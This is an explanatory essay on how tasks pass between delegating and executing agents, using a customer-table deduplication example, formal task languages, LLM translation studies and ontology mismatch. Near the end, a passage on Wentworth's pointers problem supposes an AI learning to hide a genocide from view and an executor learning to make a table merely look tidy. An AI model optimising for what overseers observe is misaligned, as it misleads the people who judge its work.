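# How tasks are translated between agents, and how agents judge whether a task is complete

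## What does it mean to give a task to another agent?

An agent delegates when it gives a task to another agent. An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, such as a person, a company, a robot, or a program built on a language model. For example, a manager might ask an assistant for a report, or a program might break a research question into parts and send each part to another program. Philosophers of language approached delegation through requests and promises, and computer scientists through logics and message formats for software agents. Engineers of language-model systems now face the same problems because their systems pass work among many models.

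In all these settings, the agent assigning the task has an idea of what it wants, but the agent doing the work receives only a description of it. The two agents can understand the task differently without noticing, and may find out only when the second says the work is finished and the first looks at the result.

The *specifier* is the agent that states the task and wants it done, and the *executor* is the agent that carries it out. Either can be human or artificial. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, covers people delegating to AI agents, AI agents delegating to each other, and AI agents delegating to people. The *task specification* is whatever the specifier communicates about the task. It may consist of words, a formula, a set of tests, a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour with a number) or a mixture of these.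 An agent's *representation* of a task is the form in which it holds the task internally, and the executor has to turn the specification into a representation it can plan from. An *acceptance criterion* is a condition that the result must meet for the specifier to treat the task as complete. A *completion claim* is the executor's statement that the task is done.

People who build and test language-model agents already distinguish between some of these things. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within what their users have authorised, separately stores the instruction the agent receives for a task, the user's true intention, and a list of actions the user does not authorise. A language model plays the user, a busy professional who does not watch the agent and replies only when the agent contacts them. If the agent asks what the user wants,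 the simulated user restates the intention in one sentence; otherwise, the agent has only the instruction and its own guesses.

The specification may also be most of what the executor sees. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research jobs, a main agent writes a brief, and a second agent works from it in a separate context and returns a report. The main agent cannot watch the second agent's steps. When the brief contained only a simple instruction, the second agent tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts that the main agent had already confirmed.

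### The customer table

In a hypothetical example, a shop keeps a table of 1,000 customer records. Sixty people appear twice and everyone else appears once, so the table describes 940 people. The specifier's request is "remove the duplicate customers".

The executor has to decide what makes two records duplicates, and it chooses to merge every pair with the same email address. This catches 45 of the 60 true pairs. The other 15 people registered under two different addresses, so they stay in the table twice. The executor also merges 10 pairs of records that belong to different people who share an email address, such as a married couple, and each of those merges loses one person. It has now removed 55 records, leaving 945 in the table, and it reports success.

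The task specification here is four words long. The executor's representation is a rule about email addresses, while the specifier's is something like "one record per person". The specifier's acceptance criterion, which nobody wrote down, is that each of the 940 people appears exactly once. The report of success is the completion claim, and the executor may make it honestly, because no two records in the table still share an address and so every duplicate it can recognise is gone.

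### The action and the goal

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, define a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action brings about. They write Delegates(A B τ) for "A delegates τ to B". They assume that delegating an action always means delegating some result of it, and that delegating a goal always means delegating at least one action that produces it, even if A doesn't know which one.

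In the customer table, the action α is merging duplicate records, and the goal g is a table in which each person appears once. Suppose the executor keeps only the action, as "merge records that share an address", and the specifier keeps only the goal. The executor considers the task complete once it has gone through the whole table, but the specifier finds 15 people listed twice and 10 missing. The two agents could agree on every fact about what happened and still disagree about whether the task is complete, because the executor checks whether the procedure was carried out and the specifier checks the state of the table.

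The opposite mismatch can occur when an executor keeps only the goal. It might delete the older record of each pair, including the purchase history. Each person would then appear once, as asked, but a specifier who had merging in mind would rightly object, because merging was part of what it wanted.

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, think the pair is too rigid. Their logic has two separate operators. SₓA means that agent x is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A, and Tₓα means that x is responsible for performing the action α. A specifier can delegate an action without mentioning any outcome, or an outcome without mentioning any means. They also refuse to add an axiom that ties actions to their effects, because they consider that link causal and think it belongs in a separate model of how the world works. So if the executor is responsible for merging records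 that share an address, it does not follow in their logic that the executor is responsible for producing one record per person.

This disagreement is perhaps not very deep. Falcone and Castelfranchi already allow the specifier to be ignorant of the action, and their phrase "some result" leaves the result unspecified. The pair of action and result seems most useful as an account of what a full task description would contain, while Norman and Reed's version is better for working out what the executor is responsible for when the specifier has given only one of the two. If the shop had delegated only "merge records that share an address", the executor would have done its job, and the fault would be in the request.

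Some recent designs for language-model agents specify both the goal of a task and what counts as completing it. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), each delegated task names its goal, the agent responsible, what that agent should produce, and when the output is ready to pass on. The delegating agent also states what content and supporting evidence the output must have. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that delegated tasks carry no explicit expectations about what counts as success, and adds a "delegation contract" to an agent protocol called LDP. In its example, the objective is to summarise the quarterly report, and a separate field lists the success criteria: at most 300 words, with revenue figures. This improves on a bare instruction, but a summary of the wrong quarter's report could meet both criteria, so writing criteria down does not guarantee that they capture the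 goal.

### Relying on an agent and asking it

Falcone and Castelfranchi use "delegation" more broadly than everyday speech does. In what they call *weak delegation*, A simply builds into its own plan something that B will do anyway. The conditions are:

- A has the achievement of τ as a goal;
- A believes that some other agent B has the power to achieve τ;
- A believes that B will achieve τ in time (and, if B is the kind of agent that has intentions, that B intends to);
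- A prefers to achieve τ through B;
- A has the goal that τ comes about through B;
- A has the goal of not doing τ itself.

The first four conditions make up A's trust in B, and the last two make up A's decision to rely on B. They all concern what A wants or believes, and B may know nothing about them. For example, the shop's owner delegates weakly by leaving the duplicates alone until Monday because the owner knows that a data team cleans the table every Sunday night. The owner hasn't sent the team a specification and can't expect a completion claim. If the duplicates are still there on Monday, the owner predicted wrongly, but the team hasn't broken a promise.

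*Strict delegation* requires a request, an acceptance and a commitment. B must believe that it can achieve τ. Once A and B agree, B is committed to A to achieve τ, believes that τ is one of A's goals, and intends to achieve it for A. A and B mutually believe all of this, along with A's reasons for relying on B, meaning that each believes it and believes that the other does.

The definition uses one letter, τ, for both the task in A's mind and the task in B's, although the two can differ. In the customer table, the specifier's τ is "one record per person" and the executor's is "one record per address". Both would sincerely say that they had agreed to remove the duplicates, and both would believe that the conditions for strict delegation held, though they had no τ in common. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that client and contractor (their words for specifier and executor) may interpret a specification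 differently, or at different levels of detail, and that conflict can follow. They also describe conflicts in which A believes that B's action does not produce the results B expects. But they set plain misunderstanding aside when they classify conflicts, because they are interested in executors that depart from the request in order to help.

Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, would not count weak delegation as delegation. They argue that delegation requires more than relying on someone. The delegating agent must also intend to communicate that reliance and have the authority to permit the action. In their example, a car owner asks a mechanic for a repair. The mechanic can refuse, and has permission to touch the car only after the request. They contrast this with a company president who sends an employee to a meeting with journalists. The employee is obliged to go and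 cannot refuse. In the version that allows refusal, they also require that the action was *forbidden* to the executor beforehand. This looks too strong, because asking a colleague to tidy the customer table would then not be delegation if the colleague was already free to do it.

The shop gave the executor permission to merge duplicates. That permission covered the married couples under the executor's rule but not under the specifier's. So a disagreement about what the task is can also be a disagreement about what the executor was allowed to do.

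In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi argues that the broad usage is more basic and that institutions add the transfer of powers and duties. Tomašev and colleagues take an institutional view, in which delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work, and so involves accountability for outcomes. The specifier can remain responsible after delegating. Norman and Reed adopt the old legal principle that whoever acts through another has acted himself. Their axiom is SₓT<sub>y</sub>α → Tₓα, which means that if x is responsible for y's being responsible for an action, then x is also responsible for the action.

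Much of this disagreement is about what the word "delegation" means. Strict delegation matters most for disputes about whether a task is complete, because only then do both agents hold some version of the task. But a strictly delegated task can still include weak delegation. The shop asked the executor to remove the duplicates, and it also relied on the executor not to lose anyone, without saying so.

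### From the request to the claim that it is done

*A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes strict delegation as a conversation with a fixed set of moves. A makes a request to B, which each party interprets as having certain "conditions of satisfaction". B can promise, decline or make a counter-offer. If B promises, B later reports that the conditions have been met. A then either declares itself satisfied, which completes the conversation successfully, or declines the report, which returns the conversation to where it stood after the promise. Either party can also propose new conditions or back out along the way.

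Winograd's conditions of satisfaction are acceptance criteria, and B's report is a completion claim. A column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM describes the same loop as a way of making a "mutually agreed" condition come true. Winograd, however, denies that the conditions are facts independent of anyone's interpretation, and says that the parties may always differ about them. On his account, the executor of the customer table made a legitimate move when it reported success, and the specifier could just as legitimately decline the report.

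The standard protocol for one software agent to request an action from another, published by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), lets the specifier cancel a request but has no message for accepting or rejecting the result. The executor refuses or agrees, though it may skip the explicit agreement if the job is quick. If it takes the job on, it must later report that it failed, that the action is done, or that the action is done together with the result. Either side can also reply at any point that it has not understood a message, which helps when an executor cannot make sense of a request. But the executor of the customer table understood its request in a sensible way that differed from what the specifier meant, so it would agree, do the merging and report that it was done, with no error in the exchange. FIPA calls the protocol a simple pattern that real applications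 will almost certainly have to elaborate, so the gap is more a limit of the pattern than a mistake in it.

### Same task, good result

With the customer table, it is easy to confuse whether the executor had the same task in mind as the specifier with whether the result is as good as the one the specifier intended.

Answering the first question requires comparing what the two agents were trying to do. One record per address and one record per person are different aims, even if nobody has worked on the table yet.

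For the second, we compare the tables. The intended one has 940 records and the actual one has 945. The counts are close because the 15 extra records and the 10 missing ones partly cancel out. Had the executor missed 10 pairs instead of 15, the table would have held exactly 940 records, with ten people in it twice and ten not in it at all. The missing records are the more serious error, because someone can remove the remaining duplicates later, while the lost customers may be gone for good unless the shop kept a copy. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how a specifier delegates it.

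An executor can produce the right result while holding the wrong task. If every customer in the shop had one private address and always used it, the same executor with the same rule would leave exactly the right 940 records, but it would still have held a different task. An executor can also hold the right task and produce a slightly wrong result. For example, it might aim at one record per person and compare names, street addresses and dates of birth, but leave one person in the table twice because a date was mistyped.

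Norman and Reed borrow a distinction from the philosopher C. L. Hamblin. A command is *extensionally* satisfied if what it called for comes about, by whatever route. *Whole-hearted* satisfaction also requires the agent to have a strategy for fulfilling the command, and to act on it, from the moment of the command onwards. A strategy q is a strategy for command i only if i is satisfied in every world where agent x follows q, or W<sub>strat</sub>(x, q) ⊆ Wᵢ. The email rule is not such a strategy, because following it on some tables leaves the request unmet. The request in the lucky shop is therefore only extensionally satisfied. Hamblin describes such cases as "It only came about by accident", and the opposite kind, where the result falls short through no fault of the agent, as "He did everything he could."

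Taken literally, the formal condition is very demanding because it requires a strategy that cannot fail. No executor has one if two people's records are indistinguishable in the data. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. An executor that had the right task but made a mistake needs to correct its work, while one that had the wrong task needs a better specification, even if this week's table is corrected. The lucky shop has no problem today, but it will have one when a married couple signs up with a joint address.

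## How does the executor turn a specification into a form it can act on?

An executor has to turn the message it receives into a form it can use to choose actions. For example, the executor working on the customer table turned "remove the duplicate customers" into a rule about email addresses. How much interpretation this takes depends on the form of the message. Some messages have fields that both agents already know how to read. Others are ordinary sentences, which the executor can translate into a formal language or keep as text and interpret again each time it chooses an action.

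### Messages with fixed fields

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a way for computers in a network to hand tasks to each other. The computer that has a task, which Smith calls the manager, announces it. Other computers bid, and the manager awards the task to one or more of them as contractors. The announcement has four main slots:

- the *task abstraction*, a brief description of the task;
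- the *eligibility specification*, the conditions that a computer must meet before it bids;
- the *bid specification*, the information that a bid must contain;
- the *expiration time*, the deadline for bids.

In Smith's example, the network maps vehicle traffic, and a manager without sensors needs signal data. The manager's task abstraction contains only the task type, SIGNAL, and the manager's position. Bidders must have a sensor and be in area A, and they must list their position and the name and type of each of their sensors. One computer offers three sensors, S1, S2 and T1, and the manager awards it the task with instructions to use S1 and S2.

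Most of this announcement is about finding the right contractor, and very little describes the work. The contractor can act on the single word SIGNAL because it has a template for that type of task, which is a set of procedures a programmer wrote earlier. A computer that lacks the template can request it. The slots use a simple language of objects, attributes and values that every computer in the network can read, and the programmer adds words for the particular application, such as SENSOR. Smith admits that deciding what to put in the slots is still difficult for the user. A person still has to do the work of interpretation in advance, which is practical when the network handles a few known types of task.

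In lecture notes on this kind of task allocation, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) say an announcement should include a description of the task, which the executor may be able to run directly, and constraints such as deadlines and quality requirements. Smith's expiration time is a deadline for bidding, not for the work, and none of his four slots specifies the required quality of the result.

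### Matching a request to an ability

A more detailed message can show which of the executor's abilities matches each part of the request. *The Ontology for Agents, Systems and Integration of Services* (Bella, Cantone and colleagues, 2024) presents OASIS 2, a shared *ontology* for describing agents and what they can do. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations that an agent uses to describe the world.

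Each agent publishes its *behaviours*. A behaviour consists of goals, and a goal consists of tasks. A task is a single operation with an action and an object the action applies to, plus a qualifier, inputs and outputs if needed. A request, which Bella and colleagues call a *plan*, has the same structure. An *entrustment* links each element of the plan, such as a goal, task, action or input, to the matching element of the performing agent's behaviour.

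Suppose someone asks a home assistant to switch on the hall lamp. The plan contains the action "switch", the qualifier "on" and the object "hall lamp". The lamp's controller has published a behaviour with the same action and qualifier, and lamps as the object. The assistant creates the entrustment by linking each of the plan's three parts to the matching part of the behaviour. When the controller acts, a record with the same structure is added to the chain, so anyone can trace the request to what happened.

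Translation here is a kind of lookup, and a failed lookup is easy to see. If the person had asked for a dim light and the controller could only switch lamps on and off, "dim" would have nothing to link to. With the email rule, by contrast, nothing showed that "customer" had turned into "address". Bella and colleagues present a design and some applications in electronic commerce, but they do not test how often real requests find a match. The design also relies on both agents using the vocabulary in the same way, and they can attach the same label to different things.

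### One sentence in three formal languages

Smith's templates and the published behaviours of OASIS 2 both require someone to describe each kind of task beforehand. A formal language with a grammar is more flexible, because the specifier can combine a small vocabulary into tasks that nobody has listed. Three such forms are common, and the same request looks quite different in each. For example, an office robot might be told to "deliver the parcel and never enter the closed room".

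The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, is the standard language of automated planning. As Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) explain in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, a planning problem consists of two files. The domain file holds the general rules: the types of object, the properties and relations that can hold, and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. The problem file holds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. For the robot, the goal might be:

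`(:goal (at parcel front-desk))`

The translator has already had to add the front desk, which the sentence never mentioned. The prohibition is harder to translate because a PDDL goal of this kind describes only the state at the end. Adding `(not (at robot closed-room))` would stop the robot from finishing in the closed room but not from driving through it. The translator can instead keep every plan out of the room by changing the domain file so that each move requires an open destination. But this makes entry impossible in the robot's model, when in fact it is only forbidden. If the only way to the desk leads through the closed room, the planner reports that no plan exists, and the specifier doesn't learn that the rule was the obstacle. Unlike the basic form, later versions of PDDL allow constraints on the whole course of a plan.

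Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes whole histories. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, a system for translating requirements into LTL, define a trace as an infinite sequence of events, which here we can think of as the states that the robot passes through. A formula is true or false of a trace. Besides the usual "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), LTL has **X** for "in the next state", **F** for "eventually", **G** for "always" and **U** for "until". The robot's task becomes:

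**F** delivered ∧ **G** ¬in_closed_room

This formula keeps both halves of the sentence, and "never" covers the whole trace. But it contains no actions, so a planner still needs a separate model of where each move leads. It has no deadline, so it is true however late the parcel arrives. It is also true if the robot delivers the parcel and then takes it away again. Finally, it doesn't distinguish between small and large violations, so entering the closed room briefly makes it false, just as staying there all day does.

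With a reward function, the executor looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering the parcel, loses 5 for entering the closed room, and loses 1 for each step it takes before the parcel arrives. The route through the room takes 4 steps and the detour takes 12. The totals are

- through the room: 10 − 5 − 4 = 1
- around it: 10 − 12 = −2

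so the robot enters the room. Raising the penalty to 20 brings the first total down to −14, and the robot takes the detour. But if a blocked corridor stretches the detour to 25 steps, its total falls to −15 and the robot goes through the room again. With any finite penalty, "never" has become a price that a long enough detour will exceed. An infinite penalty restores the ban, but then every route with even a tiny chance of straying into the room has the same expected score, and the robot can't tell a careful route from a reckless one.

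Unlike the other two forms, a reward function can express degree, such as how much better an early delivery is than a late one, or how bad a brief intrusion is compared with not delivering at all. But the sentence contains none of these numbers, so somebody has to invent them.

### Language models as translators

Writing these forms by hand takes an expert, and researchers now use language models for much of the work. A model can write the plan directly, without the formal language, but Balyo and colleagues point to 2025 results in which models made errors even on easy parts of planning, such as identifying which actions are possible in a given state. Alternatively, the model can translate the task into a formal language and a conventional program can search for the plan. LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, does this with PDDL and a planner. Lang2LTL, from the same period,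 translates robot navigation commands into LTL. The planner finds a plan for whatever task the file describes, so the result depends heavily on whether the file describes the intended task.

Translation already works well when only the goal has to be translated. Balyo and colleagues, who work for a company that uses planning to test video games, collected 90 goals from its employees. More than half came from people who had no experience of PDDL and had not seen the domain files. The goals covered eight domains, four of them modelled on games, and 45 of the 90 could not be expressed with the domain and objects available. Models had to write the PDDL goal or briefly explain why they couldn't. Six models from 2025 each answered between 92% and 96% correctly.

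The impossible goals test whether a translator will force a request into a vocabulary that doesn't fit it. The models often did this in early trials, but less often once the prompt listed reasons a goal might be inexpressible. In the final test, each model still wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 impossible requests. A planner can act on such a goal, and the specifier then receives a competent solution to a different task. The researchers counted any refusal of an impossible goal as correct without checking the explanation, so the scores may be slightly too high.

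Translating a whole problem, with its objects and initial state, gives more room for error. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models a domain file and an English description and asked for the problem file. Their system accepted a file if it was well formed and used the domain's vocabulary correctly, a planner could solve it, a validator confirmed the plan, and a second language model, the critic, judged the file faithful to the description. The system returned rejected files with feedback, for at most three attempts. The researchers then compared the files with reference versions. The table gives their results without worked examples in the prompt, for Planetarium (a benchmark with an equivalence test) and for harder problems that involve time or numerical quantities.

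| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: equivalent to reference | Time and quantities: accepted | Time and quantities: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 25.0% |

The newer models have nearly closed the gap on Planetarium. Results on the harder problems look much worse, but the last column uses a stricter test. Two files match only if they have the same objects, initial facts, goals and quantity to optimise, ignoring names, so files that describe the same task can fail to match. But some of the mismatches were real errors. Rosa and colleagues found files that left out the quantity to optimise, gave the wrong one, or had incomplete starting values. If a file minimises time when the specifier asked for the least fuel, a planner can still produce a plan that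 is valid for that file.

The critic was supposed to catch such errors. The researchers checked 24 files by hand and agreed with the critic on only 13. It had accepted 3 unfaithful files and rejected 8 faithful ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second model's approval is weak evidence that a translation is right.

Accuracy in translating sentences into temporal logic varies widely between studies. Quansah and Bonnah tested their system on a held-out tenth of a collection of 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. It produced a formula equivalent to the reference for 27.8% of requirements. The best general-purpose model in their comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, reached 15.4%, and Lang2LTL, which was built for much simpler commands, reached 2.1%. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) reports much higher success rates for a translator that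 asks the user for help when it is unsure. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, it achieved 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24%, and at the strictest target it asked for help in 4% of cases. Its test cases came from the same source as the cases used to set how readily it asks for help. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the sentences, since many of Quansah and Bonnah's requirements involve deeply nested conditions. Being able to ask for help is also an advantage.

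Newer general-purpose models may do considerably better than the ones from 2024. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) ran six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, five times on each of 15 requirements from real software documents and judged the 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that such models are becoming viable assistants for this work, with a person still involved. Fifteen requirements are too few to show how the models would do on a collection as varied as Quansah and Bonnah's.

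Getting a formula's grammar right is much easier than getting its meaning right. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts a small model to grammatical output and gives it relevant examples. With Mistral-7B, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, while the share with the right meaning rose from 7.1% to about 40%. Quansah and Bonnah's system also discards formulas that are contradictory or always true, but 71.6% of its errors were neither, so it kept them.

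The most common error among those was scope, meaning which part of the formula an operator applies to. The robot's task shows how much this can matter. Compare the earlier formula with

**F** (delivered ∧ **G** ¬in_closed_room)

which is true if, at some point, the parcel has arrived and the robot stays out of the closed room *from then on*. The robot may drive through the room on its way to the desk. The two formulas differ only in a pair of brackets, and no check for contradictions would reject either. Small words cause trouble too. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o treated "unless" in an aerospace requirement as a plain "not", when it meant "until a condition occurs".

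### Putting the formula back into words

Most specifiers can't read a temporal formula, so they can't notice a misplaced bracket. One remedy is *back-translation*, in which the system translates the formula back into ordinary language and somebody compares the result with the request.

The comparison can be automatic. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), one step translates the formula back into words, and a language model scores how well they match the original request in logic, order in time and time limits. The system returns the formula if the match is close enough and withholds it otherwise. In one example, the back-translation was a rule that, from 3 to 12 time units ahead, whenever one condition holds, a second must hold too. The model gave it 95 out of 100 for logic but only 40 for time limits, and the system withheld the formula. Separate scores are useful because a formula can get the conditions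 right and the timing wrong.

The specifier can also do the comparison. In nl2spec, an earlier tool that Newcomb and Ochoa describe, the model lists which fragment of the sentence became which fragment of the formula, and the user can correct one fragment without rewriting the rest. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) objects that users then have to reason about formal structure, and proposes that they check the meaning of the complete specification instead. It also treats the translator's accuracy and agreement with the user's intention as separate aims. This seems right, because an automatic judge can only compare the formula with the request, and the request may be a poor guide to what the specifier wants. If the executor working on the customer table had replied "I will merge all records that share an email address", a judge might well have accepted this as a reasonable reading of "remove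 the duplicate customers", while the shop's owner might have remembered the married couples who share one.

But back-translation can hide an error, because ordinary language is less exact than the formula. Quansah and Bonnah route their translations through a restricted form of English in which **G** becomes "always" and **F** becomes "eventually". Without this step, the share of correct formulas fell from 27.8% to 16.7%. But the conversion rules as printed add no brackets, so both versions of the robot's task become "eventually, delivered and always, not in_closed_room". The working system presumably keeps the brackets, since its repair step adds and removes them. A specifier who sees only a fluent sentence has no brackets to tell the two formulas apart, and would approve both or neither. A better back-translation would describe a case where they differ, such as "the robot may cross the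 closed room before it delivers the parcel".

Newcomb and Ochoa's models explained each formula by matching phrases of the requirement to parts of the logic, and the researchers suggest adding a timeline diagram for non-specialists. A diagram could show how the robot's two formulas differ. Quansah and Bonnah say human evaluation confirmed that their system's explanations were accurate, but their evaluation gives no figures for this, so it's hard to know how often a specifier would catch a wrong formula from the explanations.

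### Keeping the task as text

Many language-model agents reread the wording of the task, along with whatever has happened since, each time they choose an action. They never produce a formal version of the task.

*ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent of this kind that operates phone apps. A large model reads the instruction and the screen and writes an ordered list of subtasks. Each subtask includes a completion condition in words, such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed", and any exact text the agent must type. A smaller model then carries out the subtasks by picking one action at a time from a list, until it signals that the subtask is done or that it can't go on. It receives the current subtask, the screen and its recent actions, but not the original instruction. When the subtask list is finished, the large model compares the state of the phone with the original instruction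 and adds more subtasks if something is missing.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 kinds of phone task, the agent completed 96.3% of tasks under a generous limit on time and actions, and 81.0% under the official limit. So an agent can succeed even when its instructions pass through a chain of paraphrases. But AndroidWorld judges success by the final state of the device, and Zhang's review also looks mainly at the final state. A prohibition such as "never enter the closed room" has no natural place in a list of steps. If the large model leaves it out of the subtask "take the parcel to the front desk", the smaller model never receives it. The robot could then deliver the parcel by going through the closed room, and the final state wouldn't show the violation.

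An agent's reading of a word can also change during a task. At the start, the agent might take "the closed room" to mean the one marked as closed on the map. Ten steps later, with the map far back in its records and an open door in front of it, it might take the phrase to mean any room whose door is shut. Both readings are reasonable, and the agent would have no written translation to check them against. None of the studies above measured how often this happens. But Newcomb and Ochoa ran each model five times on the same requirement because the answers can differ, and Balyo and colleagues note that even a model on its most predictable setting can give different outputs. An agent that reinterprets its task at every step is exposed to that variation each time.

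Long inputs may reduce accuracy. When Balyo and colleagues included the full problem file in the prompt, accuracy fell on the largest problems. They suspect the length caused this, and they replaced the file with a short list of objects. An agent on a long job has a similar problem because its record of past steps keeps growing while the instruction stays one sentence long.

Text still has an advantage because it keeps everything the specifier wrote, including the parts for which no formal vocabulary exists. Half of Balyo and colleagues' test goals had no PDDL version in the domains provided. Text also lets the executor use what it learns along the way, for instance that the closed room has reopened, whereas a formula stays the same until somebody revises it.

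The two approaches can be combined. The robot could keep "deliver the parcel" as text, where some flexibility is useful, and translate only the prohibition, as **G** ¬in_closed_room. A simple program would check every move against this formula. It would stop the robot from entering the closed room however the robot interpreted "deliver" at that moment, as long as the map marked the right room as closed.

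## Can a task be translated if the two agents describe the world differently?

The formula **G** ¬in_closed_room is useful to the office robot only if its map contains a closed room. Translating a task into a formal language assumes that the executor already has terms for the things the specifier mentions, but the executor working on the customer table lacks them. The shop's owner thinks in terms of people, who marry, move house and open second email accounts. The executor has only fields, such as name, email address, street address and date of birth. No combination of fields matches "person" exactly, because one person can fill in the form differently on two occasions and two people can give the same answers. The executor has to substitute something from its own ontology for the owner's term, and the email address was a poor choice.

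### Matching two vocabularies

*Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (2023) describes *ontology alignment*, which studies how systems with different ontologies, or formal descriptions of the world, can exchange knowledge. A typical method compares the labels and structure of two ontologies and proposes pairs of matching concepts. The systems use these pairs to translate each other's messages.

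Suppose the shop's software has "customers" and a delivery company's software has "recipients". Both concepts have a name, a street address and a phone number, so an alignment method would probably pair them. The pairing fails when a customer buys a present for a friend, because the recipient is then the friend. A request to "refund the customer" would send the money to the friend instead of the person who paid.

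Agents can also work out the pairs between themselves. In some studies, each agent has limited access to the other's ontology, and they propose, reject and dispute matches until they agree on a set. In others, they describe objects to each other by their properties. *Meaning Negotiation as Inference* (2011) treats such a discussion as logical inference, and considers two agents that define "vehicle" differently. If one definition requires an engine and the other doesn't, the agents will find the difference if they discuss a bicycle. But if they discuss only cars and lorries, they may reach an agreement that fails when they first encounter a bicycle.

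Most alignment methods need complete access to both ontologies, but neither people nor language models can provide a full list of their concepts. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) reconstructs the categories that ChatGPT's answers seem to assume, though it points out that such a model doesn't use an ontology in the formal sense. Its training data may include formal ontologies, but training treats them like any other text. An alignment method could use the reconstructed categories, but the model may not keep to them in its next answer.

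### When an agent replaces its own model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a similar problem that a single agent faces when it replaces its model of the world. In one example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model, so the agent can't plan until it has translated the goal.

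De Blanc works out a translation for *finite-state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The goal is a utility function U, which gives each state of the old model, O₀, a number. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to the states of O₀. Applying φ and then U, written U∘φ, gives each state of O₁ a number. The map can also match a state of O₁ to several states of O₀, each with its own probability.

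To find φ, he also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one. If T<sup>x</sup> describes how action x changes the state and A describes which observation each state produces, the maps should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

T₁<sup>x</sup> ≈ φ⁻¹T₀<sup>x</sup>φ and A₁ ≈ A₀φ

Under the first condition, the agent can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the prediction back. Under the second, matching states produce the same observations. The same conditions apply in the other direction, and a program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch small.

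De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program got stuck on several imperfect answers, and the table uses the best map from ten runs. The last column shows that map applied to a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

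| New square | Matching old square | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "second square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly. The other goal gives half credit for standing in the middle. This is a reasonable compromise, though someone who meant "one step from the left wall" would disagree. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

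It also depends heavily on there being only one agent. De Blanc's agent holds both models and the utility function, so it can compare the models state by state. An executor has only its own model and a message. De Blanc's agent also keeps the same sensors and possible actions throughout. The right end of the old corridor matches the right end of the new one partly because they look the same to the agent. The shop's owner sees faces at the counter and the executor sees fields, so they have far less in common to match. De Blanc leaves the case of replaced sensors to later work.

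With two agents, the specifier also keeps its old model. De Blanc's agent can judge its success by the translated goal once it has changed models. The shop's owner will still be thinking in terms of people when inspecting the finished table, so the executor's translation has to satisfy someone who hasn't adopted the executor's model. That model may not be an improvement either, since the owner knows about married couples and the executor doesn't.

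### Goals about things nobody observes directly

The executor might avoid using the owner's concepts by showing the owner several versions of the table and learning which one the owner prefers. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that this can go badly wrong. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide, but few of the pictures show it. The AI may conclude that the person only wants mass killings kept out of the news. Similarly, the shop's owner probably wouldn't notice ten missing rows among a thousand, so the executor would learn to produce a table that looks tidy.

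In Wentworth's account, people's goals concern *latent variables*, which a model infers rather than observes. Trees and other people's happiness are latent variables because we infer them from what we see and hear. Someone may want a person who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and may never learn whether they are. So an executor can't replace the goal with what the specifier observes or estimates. It has to work out which things in the world, or in its own model, correspond to the latent variables in the specifier's model. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*, and part of it is defining "correspond".

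Sometimes a task refers to something that has no counterpart in the executor's description of the world. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. In the shop, a clerk might have typed an invented name to test the till, and the owner might take the record for a real customer. An executor following "one record per person" would then delete a record that the owner expects to see.

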